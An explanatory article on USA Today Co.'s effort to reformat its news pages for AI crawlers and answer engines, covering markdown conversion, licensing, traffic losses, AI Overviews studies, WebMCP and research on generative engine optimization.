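# How USA Today Co. is reformatting its journalism for AI systems to win licensing deals

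## What USA Today Co. announced and why

On August 6, 2026, Mike Reed, the chairman and chief executive of USA Today Co., told investors that the company now has to "create and format content for humans and for machines." USA Today Co. is the American newspaper group that was called Gannett until November 2025. The machines Reed meant are AI systems, including chatbots, AI search products and the programs that collect web pages for them. He wants the companies behind these systems to pay for the content they take through content licenses, which are contracts that permit an AI company to use a publisher's articles in exchange for payment. USA Today Co. already has agreements with Microsoft and Meta, and Reed said that "machine-readable" pages would add value to current deals and prepare the company for new ones.

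On August 26, Sara Guaglione described the work in *USA Today Co. is reformatting content to attract more AI licensing deals*, an article in Digiday, a trade publication on media and marketing. Kara Chiles, senior vice president of product management at USA Today Co., told Digiday that the company was testing several approaches and named one of them, converting web pages into markdown. An ordinary web page is an HTML file, which contains layout, scripts and advertising along with the text. Markdown is a plain text format that keeps the headings, links and lists but drops the layout and scripts.

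The company is also reworking its page templates and metadata, which are machine-readable page labels such as author, date, place and subject. Its staff are studying which story formats AI systems surface most often, and whether guides, or stories made up of several modules, do better than the traditional standalone article with crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages for AI companies or products. They record which crawlers visit the company's pages, how often its material appears in AI products, how many readers those products send back, and which articles Google cites in its AI-written summaries. Chiles said most of this is "probably not going to be recognizable to the human end user."

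Chiles did not say which method the company will choose. The company has also not said how many pages or titles the tests cover, what they cost, or whether any reformatted page has done better than the original. Reed told investors that staff were working on the reformatting "by the hour", while Chiles called the whole field "still a moving target". The two executives described a set of experiments, and their claim that the changes help AI systems find and cite the company's reporting was at that point an expectation.

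They also gave somewhat different reasons for the work. Reed spoke of licenses, while Chiles described the tests as part of the company's strategy for generative engine optimization (GEO), which means changing content so that AI products find, use and cite it more. Some people in the trade call this answer engine optimization (AEO). The two goals can support each other, since an AI company may pay more for material that its product cites often. But a citation earns a publisher money only if someone clicks on it, or if an AI company or an advertiser pays for it. Ameet Shah of Prohaska Consulting, a firm that advises publishers, told Digiday that the investment can be worthwhile for a publisher with unusual content, such as USA Today's mix of national and local news. Shah expects other publishers to follow slowly, starting with the large and the specialized ones.

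### The company

USA Today Co. publishes the national daily USA Today, more than 200 local US publications, and Newsquest's regional newspapers in Britain. Its LocaliQ division sells digital marketing to small and medium-sized businesses. According to PPC Land, a trade site on digital advertising, the group had revenue of $536.3 million in the second quarter of 2026, of which 47.4% was digital and 13.1% came from Newsquest. At the end of June, it owed $970.5 million and had $86.7 million in cash. These finances give the company good reason to look for income that requires little new reporting, such as fees for licensing articles it has already published.

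The company also runs its own AI answer engine, DeeperDive, built with the advertising firm Taboola. Readers of its sites have asked it more than 50 million questions since September 2025.

### How AI companies use news

AI companies use news articles in two quite different ways, and a license may cover either or both.

The first is training. A developer gathers an enormous amount of text and runs it through a language model, gradually adjusting the model's internal numerical settings so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in a passage. After training, the model keeps those settings but does not look up the articles. It may have absorbed facts, phrasing and sometimes whole passages from them, but it contains nothing published after the developer stopped collecting text.

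Retrieval happens later, when someone asks a question. The product turns the question into one or more searches and looks through pages its bots collected earlier, or sends a bot to fetch a page on the spot. It then adds the passages it finds to the model's input, next to the question, and the model writes an answer from them, usually with links. Products that work this way are called answer engines. They include ChatGPT search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) groups the Overviews with retrieval systems for this reason, and distinguishes them from chatbots that answer only from what they learned in training.

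In May 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office took the position that training, retrieval and search "require separate consideration" (Brinsa, 2026, *Journalism Is Being Rebuilt for Buyers Without Browsers*). A publisher that sells training rights has therefore not necessarily sold retrieval rights, and a careful contract states which rights it grants.

The difference between training and retrieval also affects what a newspaper group can sell. An archive is valuable for training, but a developer that has trained on it once has less need to license it again. News such as yesterday's council vote or this morning's injury report is useful only through retrieval, and there is new demand for it every day. Reed's pitch fits retrieval better: on the August call, he said that the company offers "trusted real time content" and wants recurring, long-term relationships. The reformatting also fits retrieval,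 because an answer engine that fetches a page during a conversation has to be able to extract the text quickly.

USA Today Co. is also offering AI companies access to its pages. It blocks about 99% of the AI bots that identify themselves by name when they request a page, and admits those whose owners have an approved relationship with it.

### Fewer visitors and less advertising

Publishers have long let search engines copy their pages because search results sent back readers who saw advertisements or bought subscriptions. USA Today Co.'s accounts show that this exchange has weakened over the past year. The table draws on quarterly reports from Gannett (2025) and, after its name change, USA Today Co.; PPC Land's coverage; and Griffin's (2026) account of the November investor call, *What USA Today (TDAY) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*.

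| Quarter | Average monthly unique visitors | Digital advertising revenue | Change in advertising on a year earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 187 million | $87.2 million | up | Gannett |
| Q4 2025 | 179 million | $94.4 million | up 1.8% | USA Today Co. |
| Q1 2026 | 180 million | $80.9 million | down about 3% | USA Today Co., PPC Land |
| Q2 2026 | 158 million | $79.8 million | down 9.2% | PPC Land |
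| Q3 2026 | 161 million | about $75 million | down 13.9% | Griffin |

The last revenue figure is calculated from the reported 13.9% drop from $87.2 million. Each visitor figure combines two measurements made with different tools. The research firm Comscore counts the American audience, and the company counts the British audience with Adobe's analytics software. News traffic also varies with elections and sports seasons, so the soundest comparison is between the same quarter of two years. From the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, the company lost 26 million monthly visitors, or 13.9%. Its digital advertising revenue fell by the same percentage, but this is a coincidence, because several things besides the audience reduced advertising revenue.

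Digital advertising revenue in the second quarter was $8.1 million lower than a year earlier. In August, Trisha Gosser, the chief financial officer, gave three causes: changes in search, the loss of a partner that sold programmatic advertising (ad space auctioned by software), and a policy change at an unnamed platform that hurt one of the company's sponsored-link partners. Gosser said the three were "fairly equal in size". A third of the shortfall is $2.7 million, about half of one percent of the quarter's total revenue. The gross loss from search was probably somewhat larger, since growth in premium advertising offset part of it, but on these figures search did not cause most of the fall.

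Advertising did worse in the third quarter, though the audience had stopped shrinking. Griffin reports that search traffic was again lower than a year earlier but no lower than in the second quarter. Indirect advertising, which includes programmatic sales and sponsored content recommendations, fell 32%, to a rate of about $100 million a year. Gosser named much the same causes as before, this time identifying the policy as Google's spam policy. Google is therefore responsible for two of the three causes, and only the one concerning search involves AI. Advertising sold directly by the company's own staff returned to growth, but not by enough to make up the difference.

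Management responded with a program to cut annual costs by $100 million, partly through job cuts, and lowered its forecast for the year. In Editor and Publisher's *USA TODAY announces $100 million cost-cutting program as quarterly revenue falls 7.4%*, Reed attributes the pressure on the quarter to inflation and changes in consumer search. According to Gosser, the timing of expected AI licenses also contributed to the lower forecast. Revenue in "digital other", the category that includes those licenses, still rose 24.8%.

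The company's tone has changed since 2025. When publishers reported their results for the third quarter of that year, Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings* counted USA Today Co. among those that seemed to play down the loss of referrals, and the company could still point to a small increase in traffic. In August 2026, Reed instead told analysts that whether the company had 180 million visitors or 140 million mattered less than the revenue it earned from each visitor.

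Results at People Inc., the owner of *People* magazine and the recipe site Allrecipes, give that argument some support. *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that sessions on the company's core websites fell 26% in the third quarter of 2026, while its digital advertising fell only 8%. The comparison with USA Today Co. is loose because sessions and unique visitors are different measures, but a publisher can evidently lose much of its traffic and keep most of its advertising if it sells the remainder well. USA Today Co., with its falling indirect sales, has so far done this less well. That makes a license fee more attractive, because an AI company pays it whether or not readers visit the page.

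### Do AI Overviews take the clicks?

Kristin Roberts, who heads the company's media division, attributed the drop in visitors to fewer referrals from traditional search as people change how they find content. AI Overviews are the most obvious possible cause. By mid-2026 they appeared on about 40% of Google searches in the United States, according to *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026). Studies of their effect on clicks seem to conflict, with estimates ranging from a loss of almost half to a small gain in traffic, so the designs of the studies matter.

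The best evidence comes from an experiment by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen, who work at the Indian School of Business and Carnegie Mellon University respectively. In early 2026 they recruited 1,065 people who used Chrome on desktop computers and had each install a custom browser extension. They randomly assigned participants to see Google either as usual or with AI Overviews removed by the extension, then recorded two weeks of browsing. They report in ProMarket that the appearance of an Overview cut clicks on unpaid results by 39.8% and raised the number of searches that ended without any click by 34.5%. Clicks on sponsored links and the number of searches people made did not change.

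Participants were assigned at random, so the two groups differed only by chance in who they were and what they wanted to know. The summaries themselves must therefore explain the gap. An earlier version of the paper put the loss at 38%. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* cites a second randomized experiment, by Wang and colleagues, which also found a loss of about 40%.

In a June 2026 revision of their study, Agarwal and Sen found no measurable difference in quality between clicks made with Google's AI summaries present and clicks made with them removed, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*. They compared how often visitors left a site at once, how long they stayed and how often they went back to the search page. The result counts against Google's suggestion that the lost clicks are the less valuable ones. If it holds for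 news sites, the visits that publishers lost were worth about as much to advertisers as those they kept.

The experiment included only desktop Chrome users, as PPC Land notes, so it does not cover phones, where people read much of their news. It measured clicks to websites of every kind, not only news sites. It also lasted two weeks, which is too short for people to form new habits, such as no longer clicking the links at all.

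An older and more widely quoted Pew Research Center study examined 68,879 Google searches that about 900 American adults made in March 2025. People clicked on a conventional search result in 15% of visits to pages without an AI summary and in 8% of visits to pages with one. That is a 47% drop, slightly larger than the experiment found. People clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

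Google decided when to show a summary, so Pew's comparison was not randomized. A question with a short factual answer may both trigger a summary and need no click, in which case some of the gap would have existed without any AI. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a paper on the browsing data, also shows that the researchers inferred clicks from the next address a person visited. They counted a click on a summary's source only if the source was one of the first three, the most that a desktop page displayed without a further click. These choices may have moved the figures slightly, but they can hardly account for a difference this large, and the experiment has since confirmed that most of it is probably real.

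By contrast, a study of 44 large American publishers found that their combined traffic from unpaid search results rose by 5% after AI Overviews launched. PPC Land, which reports the figure, says the gains went mainly to institutional brands.

All three results can be true, because they measure different things. Agarwal and Sen estimated how a summary affects clicks on the searches where it appears. Pew compared searches with and without summaries. The study of 44 publishers measured total search traffic to a particular group of sites, before and after. That total is the number of searches multiplied by the share that end in a click on one of those sites. Suppose that summaries appear on 40% of searches and remove 40% of the clicks there. If clicks are otherwise spread evenly, the loss over all searches is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The loss is smaller if summaries tend to appear on searches where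 people seldom clicked anyway. A group of publishers could lose 16% this way and still end 5% ahead if searches that lead to its sites grew by a quarter, since 0.84 × 1.25 is 1.05. It could also offset the loss by taking a larger share of the remaining clicks from smaller rivals. A rise of 5% doesn't show how much traffic would have risen without the summaries, which the experiment was designed to measure.

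Other data also suggest a widening gap between publishers. Small publishers lost 60% of their search traffic over two years, according to data from the analytics firm Chartbeat cited by PPC Land. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade body for premium publishers, in which the median member received 10% less traffic from Google Search over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year before, and twice as many members reported losses as gains. Only ten of the 50 biggest English-language news sites grew in October 2026, according to *NYT traffic gains 11%* (Rijo, 2026). The New York Times was one of them, while the Indian site News18 lost 58% of its visits. Averages, and totals dominated by a few very large brands, hide most of these differences.

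USA Today Co. lost visitors despite being a large, old brand, and AI Overviews probably explain part of the loss, but they do not explain its timing well. Google introduced the summaries in the United States in May 2024, and more than a year later the company still counted 187 million visitors. Most of the decline came in a single quarter, the spring of 2026, and then it stopped. A gradual spread of summaries should have produced a steadier decline. The company had already reported fewer referrals from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, in the first quarter. Changes of that kind, or in how Google ranks its results, may have contributed. The company has not published a breakdown of visits by source, so nobody outside it can tell how much of the loss each cause explains.

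Search still sends the company readers during big events. Its coverage of the 2026 soccer World Cup drew 97 million page views, nearly 65% of them through search. But Reed told analysts in August that search brings in little revenue and that many of the visitors it sends are "one and done", and would not rule out blocking Google's crawler within nine to fifteen months.

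## How a news page is converted for machines

USA Today Co. has named only one technique, Markdown conversion, and has not said which software it uses. Two vendors, Cloudflare and TollBit, describe their conversion software in some detail. Cloudflare's network delivers and protects websites, and TollBit runs a marketplace where AI companies pay publishers for access to their pages. Both vendors' software converts the finished web page, so journalists can write and publish as before.

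A short invented article can show the steps. When a reader opens it on the site of the equally invented Harlan Falls Courier, the browser receives roughly this:

```html
<html>
<head>
  <title>Council delays Mill Street bridge repair</title>
  <meta name="description" content="Work moves to April.">
  <script src="/ads/auction.js"></script>
  <script type="application/ld+json">
    {"@type": "NewsArticle",
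     "headline": "Council delays Mill Street bridge repair",
     "author": "Dana Ruiz",
     "datePublished": "2026-11-17T21:40",
     "dateModified": "2026-11-18T09:15",
     "contentLocation": "Harlan Falls, Ohio"}
  </script>
</head>
<body>
  <nav><a href="/news">News</a> <a href="/sports">Sports</a></nav>
  <div class="ad-slot" id="top-banner"></div>
  <article>
    <h1 class="headline-xl">Council delays Mill Street bridge repair</h1>
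    <header class="byline">By Dana Ruiz</header>
    <p class="body-text">The council voted 5-2 on Tuesday to put off
      repairs to the <a href="/bridge">Mill Street bridge</a>.</p>
    <div class="newsletter-box">Get the Courier by email</div>
    <h2 class="subhead">What it will cost</h2>
    <p class="body-text">The delay adds $140,000 to the price.</p>
    <aside class="note">Correction: An earlier version of this
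      story gave the vote as 4-3.</aside>
  </article>
  <footer>About us | Privacy | Careers</footer>
</body>
</html>
```

A real page would be several hundred times as long, and most of the extra length would be scripts and styling.

The converter first looks for the part of the page that holds the story. Here an `article` tag marks it. On pages without such a tag, the software has to rely on clues, such as where the longest paragraphs are. It then removes the menu, the advertising slot, the scripts, the newsletter box and the footer. In what remains, it replaces each HTML tag with a much shorter markdown sign: one number sign for the headline, two for a subheading, brackets for a link. Finally, it puts the metadata in a block at the top:

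```markdown
---
title: Council delays Mill Street bridge repair
author: Dana Ruiz
published: 2026-11-17 21:40
corrected: 2026-11-18 09:15
place: Harlan Falls, Ohio
rights: search and AI answers yes, training no
---

# Council delays Mill Street bridge repair

The council voted 5-2 on Tuesday to put off repairs to the
[Mill Street bridge](/bridge).

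## What it will cost

The delay adds $140,000 to the price.

Correction: An earlier version of this story gave the vote as 4-3.
```

This converter keeps the story's wording. It takes the author, times and place from the block labeled `application/ld+json`, which contains JSON-LD, a structured data format that search engines and AI systems use to interpret a page. The visible byline was in a `header` tag, which the converter discarded along with the menu and footer, so the author's name would have been lost without the JSON-LD. Nothing on the page corresponded to the line about rights, so the publisher would have to supply it.

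The example is tidier than what the vendors produce. Cloudflare's *Markdown for Agents* describes a format in which the block at the top contains only a title, a description and an image. Cloudflare copies any JSON-LD to the end of the file and puts the statement of rights in the response header, the technical lines that a server sends with a page. TollBit's *Agent Sites* describes a response with separate fields for the main text, header, footer and metadata.

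### How each visitor gets the right version

A site that keeps two versions of a page has to send each visitor the right one. One method is content negotiation, in which a request for a page can list the formats the visitor accepts, so the server doesn't have to identify the visitor. A browser asks for HTML, while a bot can ask for markdown. When Cloudflare's network receives a request for markdown, it fetches the HTML from the publisher's server, converts it on the spot and returns the result.

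Content negotiation works only if the bot requests a format other than HTML. Claude Code and OpenCode, two AI agents that write software, already do, but Suganthan, who logged such requests for 44 days, found that most crawlers do not. A publisher that relied on content negotiation alone would therefore still send HTML to most crawlers.

TollBit sets up a separate subdomain for bots, and the publisher configures its content delivery network, the system of servers that distributes its pages, to redirect selected bots there. The publisher decides which bots can access the subdomain, what they can see and what they pay. A redirect works on bots that don't request markdown, but the publisher has to recognize them first, which is hard when a bot identifies itself as an ordinary browser. USA Today Co. already tracks which bots it has approved, so it could add a redirect for them fairly easily.

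The publisher can also put the machine version at a separate address, as a markdown copy of each page or a feed that lists new articles in a format such as RSS or JSON. Website Spec's *Machine-readable formats*, a guide for web developers, recommends feeds because a bot can find new articles with one request instead of crawling many pages. A feed suits a licensee especially well because the publisher and licensee can agree on which fields it will contain and whether it will include the full text.

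### What can go wrong

Software that removes clutter from a news page can also remove part of the article. In the example, the correction is in an `aside` tag, which websites also use for promotional boxes. If the converter mistook the correction for a promotion and removed it, the markdown would still give the right vote, but an AI system that had stored the earlier version would get no notice that 4-3 was wrong.

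Cloudflare's method also makes corrections harder to detect. Web servers can report when a page last changed, which lets a returning bot request the page only if it is newer than the bot's copy. Cloudflare drops that information from converted pages because it cannot answer such requests for them. The bot has to download the page again and check the metadata for a new date, which appears only if the newsroom's software updates it.

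*Optimizing your site for agentic visitors* (2026), by the vendor TollBit, acknowledges that complex tables can lose some of their meaning in conversion, and that markdown captures only a snapshot of a live data feed or an interactive map. On election night, for example, an AI system could mistake a county's 9:40 p.m. results for the final count. Text hidden until the reader clicks also needs care, and Cloudflare gives tabbed panels as an example. TollBit lets publishers leave out captions, but a caption may be the only place where a story identifies the people in a photograph.

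Links can also fail. The bridge link in the example gives only a path, `/bridge`, which works on the Courier's site but not when the text appears elsewhere. John Mueller of Google has questioned whether bots can follow markdown links properly and called serving them markdown "a stupid idea", according to Search Engine Journal.

Paywalls can cause more expensive conversion errors. Some sites send the whole article to every visitor and use a script to hide it from nonsubscribers, so a converter that discards scripts would expose the full text. Other sites send nonsubscribers only the opening paragraphs. If the converter receives that version, the markdown would contain only those paragraphs, even for a licensee that had paid for the whole story.

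When Cloudflare converts a page, it adds a rights statement that permits AI training, search and use in AI answers, unless the publisher's server sends its own. The statement expresses a preference and does not control access to the page. A publisher that sells licenses still has to check this default, because otherwise it could be telling AI companies that they may train on its articles while trying to sell them that right.

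Finally, the two versions may stop matching. The risk is small when software converts the current page at each request, though a misconfigured cache (a store of recently requested pages) may send the markdown to a human reader or the HTML to a bot. The risk is greater with separate feeds. Website Spec warns that a feed can go out of date when an export breaks unnoticed, and that dates may not be updated. A bot will probably pass on outdated information that a human reader might have reported to the newsroom.

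### Who saves the money

The main argument for markdown is that it takes fewer tokens than HTML. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process, and AI companies usually charge by the token. According to Cloudflare, a heading that takes 12 to 15 tokens in HTML takes about 3 in markdown. One of Cloudflare's own blog posts takes 16,180 tokens in HTML and 3,150 in markdown, a reduction of 80.5%.

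TollBit claims an average reduction of 90%. It also published figures for ten news and magazine articles that AI companies had paid to access through its system. The table shows four of these articles, along with Cloudflare's post.

| Page | HTML | Markdown | Cut in tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare blog post | 16,180 tokens | 3,150 tokens | 80.5% | Cloudflare |
| Mirror article | 448.9 KB | 12.8 KB | 97.5% | TollBit |
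| Forbes article | 1,201.2 KB | 41.0 KB | 97.1% | TollBit |
| Mashable article | 304.0 KB | 51.9 KB | 81.5% | TollBit |
| Reader's Digest article | 256.9 KB | 77.1 KB | 56.1% | TollBit |

The ten cuts average about 91%, which matches TollBit's claim, although the company chose the sample. Commercial news pages probably shrink more than Cloudflare's post because they carry more advertising code. A page cut by 80% keeps a fifth of its original tokens, eight times the share kept by a page cut by 97.5%. The percentage depends as much on how bloated the original page was as on how clean the result is. For example, the Forbes article has a far higher percentage than the Mashable one, but their markdown files are fairly similar in size.

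The token savings go to whoever pays to run the model, normally the AI company. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million input tokens, reading Cloudflare's post in markdown instead of HTML would save 1.3 cents each time, or $13,030 over a million readings. Shorter pages also leave more room in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Ten pages the size of that post would fill 161,800 tokens as HTML and 31,500 as markdown.

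This calculation assumes that the AI company would otherwise feed raw HTML to its model, but many do not. Cloudflare itself describes converting HTML to markdown as a common step in AI systems. If a buyer's own software already reduces the post to 4,000 tokens, the publisher's version saves only 850 tokens per reading, or $850 over a million readings, about a fifteenth of the first figure. The buyer might also save some computing and maintenance, since it would no longer have to adapt its software to every redesign of the site, but this small convenience is unlikely to raise the price of a license much.

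Speed may matter more to an AI company that fetches pages while a user waits for an answer. TollBit claims it delivers an article in 0.25 seconds, whereas fetching and processing a large HTML page can take from a few seconds to more than a minute. The longest times are presumably for pages that a bot has to load in full, including scripts. The company cannot avoid this wait by stripping the HTML, because it has to fetch the page first.

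The publisher itself saves on bandwidth. A bot that loads a full page may download images, styling and scripts it doesn't need, and the publisher pays its content delivery network to send them. A 10 KB markdown file costs less to deliver than a 200 KB page. The amount USA Today Co. could save depends on how many bots it still serves.

Conversion is also cheap to adopt. Cloudflare includes it in its paid plans at no extra cost. TollBit has built its tools into Arc XP, a publishing platform many newspapers use. Digiday reports that neither company will charge publishers for the tools. The Philadelphia Inquirer plans to use them. If any newspaper can produce markdown by changing a setting, the format alone gives USA Today Co. little advantage over its competitors in a negotiation.

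### Metadata, templates and modular stories

The other changes that Chiles described are harder for competitors to copy, because they depend on what the newsroom knows and how it writes.

A template is the common frame into which publishing software places each story. Changing a template changes every article that uses it, whereas fixing pages one at a time would be impractical for a company with so many local titles. Templates also determine what survives conversion. Cloudflare's converter passes on an author, a time or a place in labeled form only if the template has already put it in the JSON-LD. A template can also mark corrections consistently, so that converters can be built to keep them.

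Place is probably the most valuable label for local news. The invented story mentions "the council" and "Tuesday", which a subscriber in Harlan Falls can identify but an AI system that has extracted a single paragraph cannot. Many American towns also share a name, and a state or county label lets a search program distinguish them. Good metadata can prevent an answer engine from overlooking the story or attaching it to the wrong town, although it cannot make anyone want the story.

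Chiles said the company is looking for cases where what is "good for the human is good for the machine." Clear headings and correct labels meet that test because they also help search engines and the screen readers that blind people use, so they would keep some value even if no AI company paid for them.

Modular stories also change the writing itself. A traditional news article begins with the latest development and relies on the reader to remember context from earlier paragraphs. Answer engines usually retrieve passages, and a passage from the middle of such an article can be hard to understand. In the example, "The delay adds $140,000 to the price" mentions neither the bridge nor the total cost. A guide to the bridge repair could have separate modules on the cost, the detours and the schedule, each with its own heading and enough context to be understood on its own. When the council votes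 again, an editor updates only the schedule.

Modular guides have drawbacks. A module can be read without a qualification that appears elsewhere in the guide, so each one has to repeat it. A single date for the page no longer shows which parts are new, so the template would need a date for every module. Editors also have to keep old guides current, whereas they can leave old news articles unchanged. Readers see the modules, unlike metadata, and may find the repetition tedious.

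### What other publishers have chosen

Time has gone furthest with this conversion. Digiday's *How Time and others are rebuilding parts of the web* reports that the magazine is converting all its pages into markdown through TollBit. In June 2026, Time began blocking all AI bots by default and then admitted about 70, according to the media journalist Ulrike Langer. It redirects these bots to the markdown pages and sends human readers to the ordinary site. Converting every page is relatively safe for Time because it dropped the paywall on its archive in 2023, so the markdown contains nothing that readers would have to pay for. Its chief operating officer, Mark Howard, expects the change to make Time more visible in AI search, which would support a consulting service it sells to brands.

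The Economist depends on subscriptions and has been more careful. According to Digiday's *The Economist prepares for a two‑track internet*, the company began with marketing copy and sales material for business customers, all of which was already outside the paywall. Josh Muncke, the group's vice president of generative AI, said that content for agents should have "clear structure, questions and answers, ideally text." The company is therefore building plain question-and-answer versions of sales pages that people see with comparisons and graphics. The ChatGPT app it launched in May also uses only material that was already free. It displays only charts from The Economist's tracker of Donald Trump's approval ratings.

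The French newspaper Le Monde is trying to detect whether an AI agent is acting for a paying subscriber, who would presumably be entitled to the full text. USA Today Co. has both free and subscriber-only articles, so it will have to solve the same problem before it can convert everything as Time did.

Scott Messer, an independent publishing consultant, doubts that most publishers should build for agents. He told Digiday that the work is pure cost unless it brings a click, an ad impression or a payment. He would do it only for a publisher that sees long-term value in having AI systems find and cite its work. His objection applies less to basic conversion, which vendors have made almost free, than to new story formats, which take editors' time, and WebMCP, which takes developers' time.

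### WebMCP

Another major news publisher, which Digiday does not name, is testing WebMCP (Web Model Context Protocol), a proposed web standard from Google and Microsoft. According to the technical documents, a page using WebMCP offers a list of actions, called tools, that an agent in the user's browser can perform, and the agent receives data only if one of the tools returns it. This is narrower than Digiday's description of WebMCP as a way for websites to share structured data directly with AI agents.

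WebMCP's name causes some confusion with Anthropic's original Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to outside software and data through a server. MCP includes a category called resources, which covers documents that an AI application can read. WebMCP runs inside the browser and leaves resources out (InfoQ, 2026).

Suppose that a subscriber asks the AI agent in a browser what the Harlan Falls Courier has reported about the bridge since June. With WebMCP, the exchange would run as follows:

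1. The browser opens the Courier's site, and a script on the page registers a tool named `search_articles`. The registration includes a description in plain language, a schema (a formal list of the inputs that the tool accepts, such as topic and earliest date) and the function that does the searching.
2. The agent asks the browser which tools the page offers.
3. The agent chooses `search_articles` and fills in "Mill Street bridge" and "June 1, 2026".
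4. The browser runs the function within the page, where the subscriber is already logged in.
5. The function returns the headlines, dates and text of the matching articles, and the agent uses them to write its answer.

Without WebMCP, the agent would have to find the search box, type in it, read the results page and open the articles one by one. The publisher can mark the tool as read-only to indicate to the agent that a search will not change anything on the site. *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) also describes a way to declare the format of the results, available from Chrome 159. For simple cases, developers can add a few labels to an existing search form instead of writing a new function.

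WebMCP can save agents a lot of time and tokens on tasks that take several steps, but an agent that only needs to read one article has few steps to save. Idan Levin, whose company published a benchmark of multi-step tasks, reported that agents using ordinary page controls used roughly five to ten times as many tokens as agents using WebMCP and took four to five times as long.

The publishing executive who spoke to Digiday hoped WebMCP would bring more citations in AI search and lower the cost of serving bots, but it is poorly suited to both. Google (2026) explains in its documentation that an agent has to visit a site to find out whether it has tools, and that WebMCP is designed mainly for a local browser with a person present. Crawlers that collect pages for an answer engine usually run with no person present. The publisher also has to deliver at least one full page before the agent can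 call a tool, so it saves only on the pages the agent no longer needs to open. The executive's third reason, that a standard way to connect articles with AI systems could help the publisher's own AI products, is more convincing.

WebMCP is still an experiment. The Web Machine Learning Community Group publishes the draft, *WebMCP*, through the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web. The draft states that it is neither a W3C standard nor on the path to becoming one. In June 2026, Chrome opened an origin trial, which lets developers use a new feature on live websites for a limited time. Chromestatus's *Intent to Experiment* had set out the Chrome team's plan in May to end the trial with version 156 and release the feature in version 157. That schedule seems to have slipped, since Google's documentation of November 26 still lists WebMCP as a trial, though it already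 covers features for versions 159 and 160. On November 5, an unofficial guide called *WebMCP* also listed a trial in Microsoft's Edge browser and support in ChatGPT's desktop app.

Other browser makers have not agreed to adopt it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is discussing changes with the designers. Web Platform DX's *document.modelContext*, a reference page on browser support, lists the position of Apple's Safari as "oppose". The team behind WebKit, Safari's engine, argues that developers should improve the HTML of pages that agents find hard to use, which would also help people with disabilities. Hidde's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* also quotes the team's objection that an agent still has to interpret each tool from a description that may be ambiguous or false.

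The W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews how proposals would affect the web as a whole, has not reached a verdict on WebMCP. In an interim comment of October 26 (W3C TAG, *Incubation*, 2026), the group acknowledged that agents are often slow and unreliable on ordinary pages and that WebMCP addresses this. But it was concerned that sites would duplicate their content for agents and that some might eventually offer functions people cannot reach, and it asked the designers to consider a new name. Parts of the interface have already changed several times this year (Nabors, *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, 2026), so a newspaper that builds tools for it now will probably have to revise them.

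## Whether reformatted pages are cited more often

WebMCP suits agents that perform tasks, whereas most of the work USA Today Co. has described is meant to get its articles cited. So far there is little evidence that markdown increases citations. There is better evidence for headlines and paragraphs that match the questions people ask, though it comes from subjects other than news.

### From a page to a citation

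Suppose someone asks ChatGPT when work on the Mill Street bridge will begin. Several things have to happen before the answer can cite the Harlan Falls Courier:

1. ChatGPT decides to search the web.
2. The Courier's server admits OpenAI's bot. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* tells site owners not to block a bot called OAI-SearchBot if they want their text in ChatGPT's summaries.
3. OpenAI, or a search provider it uses, adds the page to an index.
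4. ChatGPT turns the question into search queries of its own and retrieves a set of candidate pages.
5. Software extracts the text of those pages and, in many systems, cuts it into passages.
6. The model writes an answer from some of the passages and attaches links to some of the pages.

*Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded these steps for 80 questions, each asked 20 times. With the GPT-5.5 Instant model, ChatGPT retrieved about 23 main candidates per answer and cited six or seven pages. It never searched for the user's exact words. For a typical question, 44.5% of the candidates appeared in only one of the 20 runs.

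Format doesn't affect the first two steps. It could matter a little for indexing if a page's text appears only after scripts run. Labels and headlines could affect retrieval, clean text could prevent misreading, and clearly marked sections could make a passage easier to cite.

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a critical survey of 45 studies, writes the chance of a citation as a product:

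chance of a citation = chance of a search × chance of retrieval after a search × chance of a citation after retrieval

With invented figures of 50%, 2% and 30%, ChatGPT would cite the page in 0.30% of answers. An edit that raised the last figure to 36% would raise the total to 0.36%. But if the edit also made the page harder to find, and retrieval fell from 2% to 1.5%, the total would fall to 0.27%. An experiment that begins with pages already retrieved would not measure the drop in retrieval, so the edit would look successful.

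A citation also doesn't prove that the model used the page. An answer can link to a newspaper that contributed almost nothing to it, or take a fact from a newspaper without linking to it. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) therefore distinguishes between which sources an answer cites and how much each one contributes to it.

### The first GEO experiments

Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term generative engine optimization in a paper first released in November 2023. As Martinez describes their experiment, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the top five Google results for each of 10,000 queries, and it wrote answers with citations. They rewrote one of the five pages in nine ways, for example by adding statistics or quotations, and measured the share of the answer that the model attributed to that page, giving more weight to text near the beginning of the answer. Adding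 quotations raised that share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. Stuffing the page with keywords reduced it to 17.7%.

The first result is the main source of the claim that GEO can raise visibility by "up to 40%". The researchers gave the model the page directly, so they didn't test whether GEO affects retrieval. They also didn't test file formats. The five pages' shares add up to 100%, so one page can gain share only if others lose it.

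Later experiments were much less encouraging. Puerto and colleagues tested 54 combinations of method and subject area in 2025 and found a significant gain in three, none of them in question answering. Kim and colleagues added retrieval to the test, using a collection of 171,003 documents, and found that optimizing a page's body text made it about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 search results and reduced final citations by 6%. In 252,000 trials by Vishwakarma and colleagues, a page's relevance to the question and its position among the sources mattered most, while formatting alone had weak effects. Martinez found no technique in the 45 studies that had a stable effect, over time and across products, on whether answer engines find a page.

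### The case for markdown and the reply

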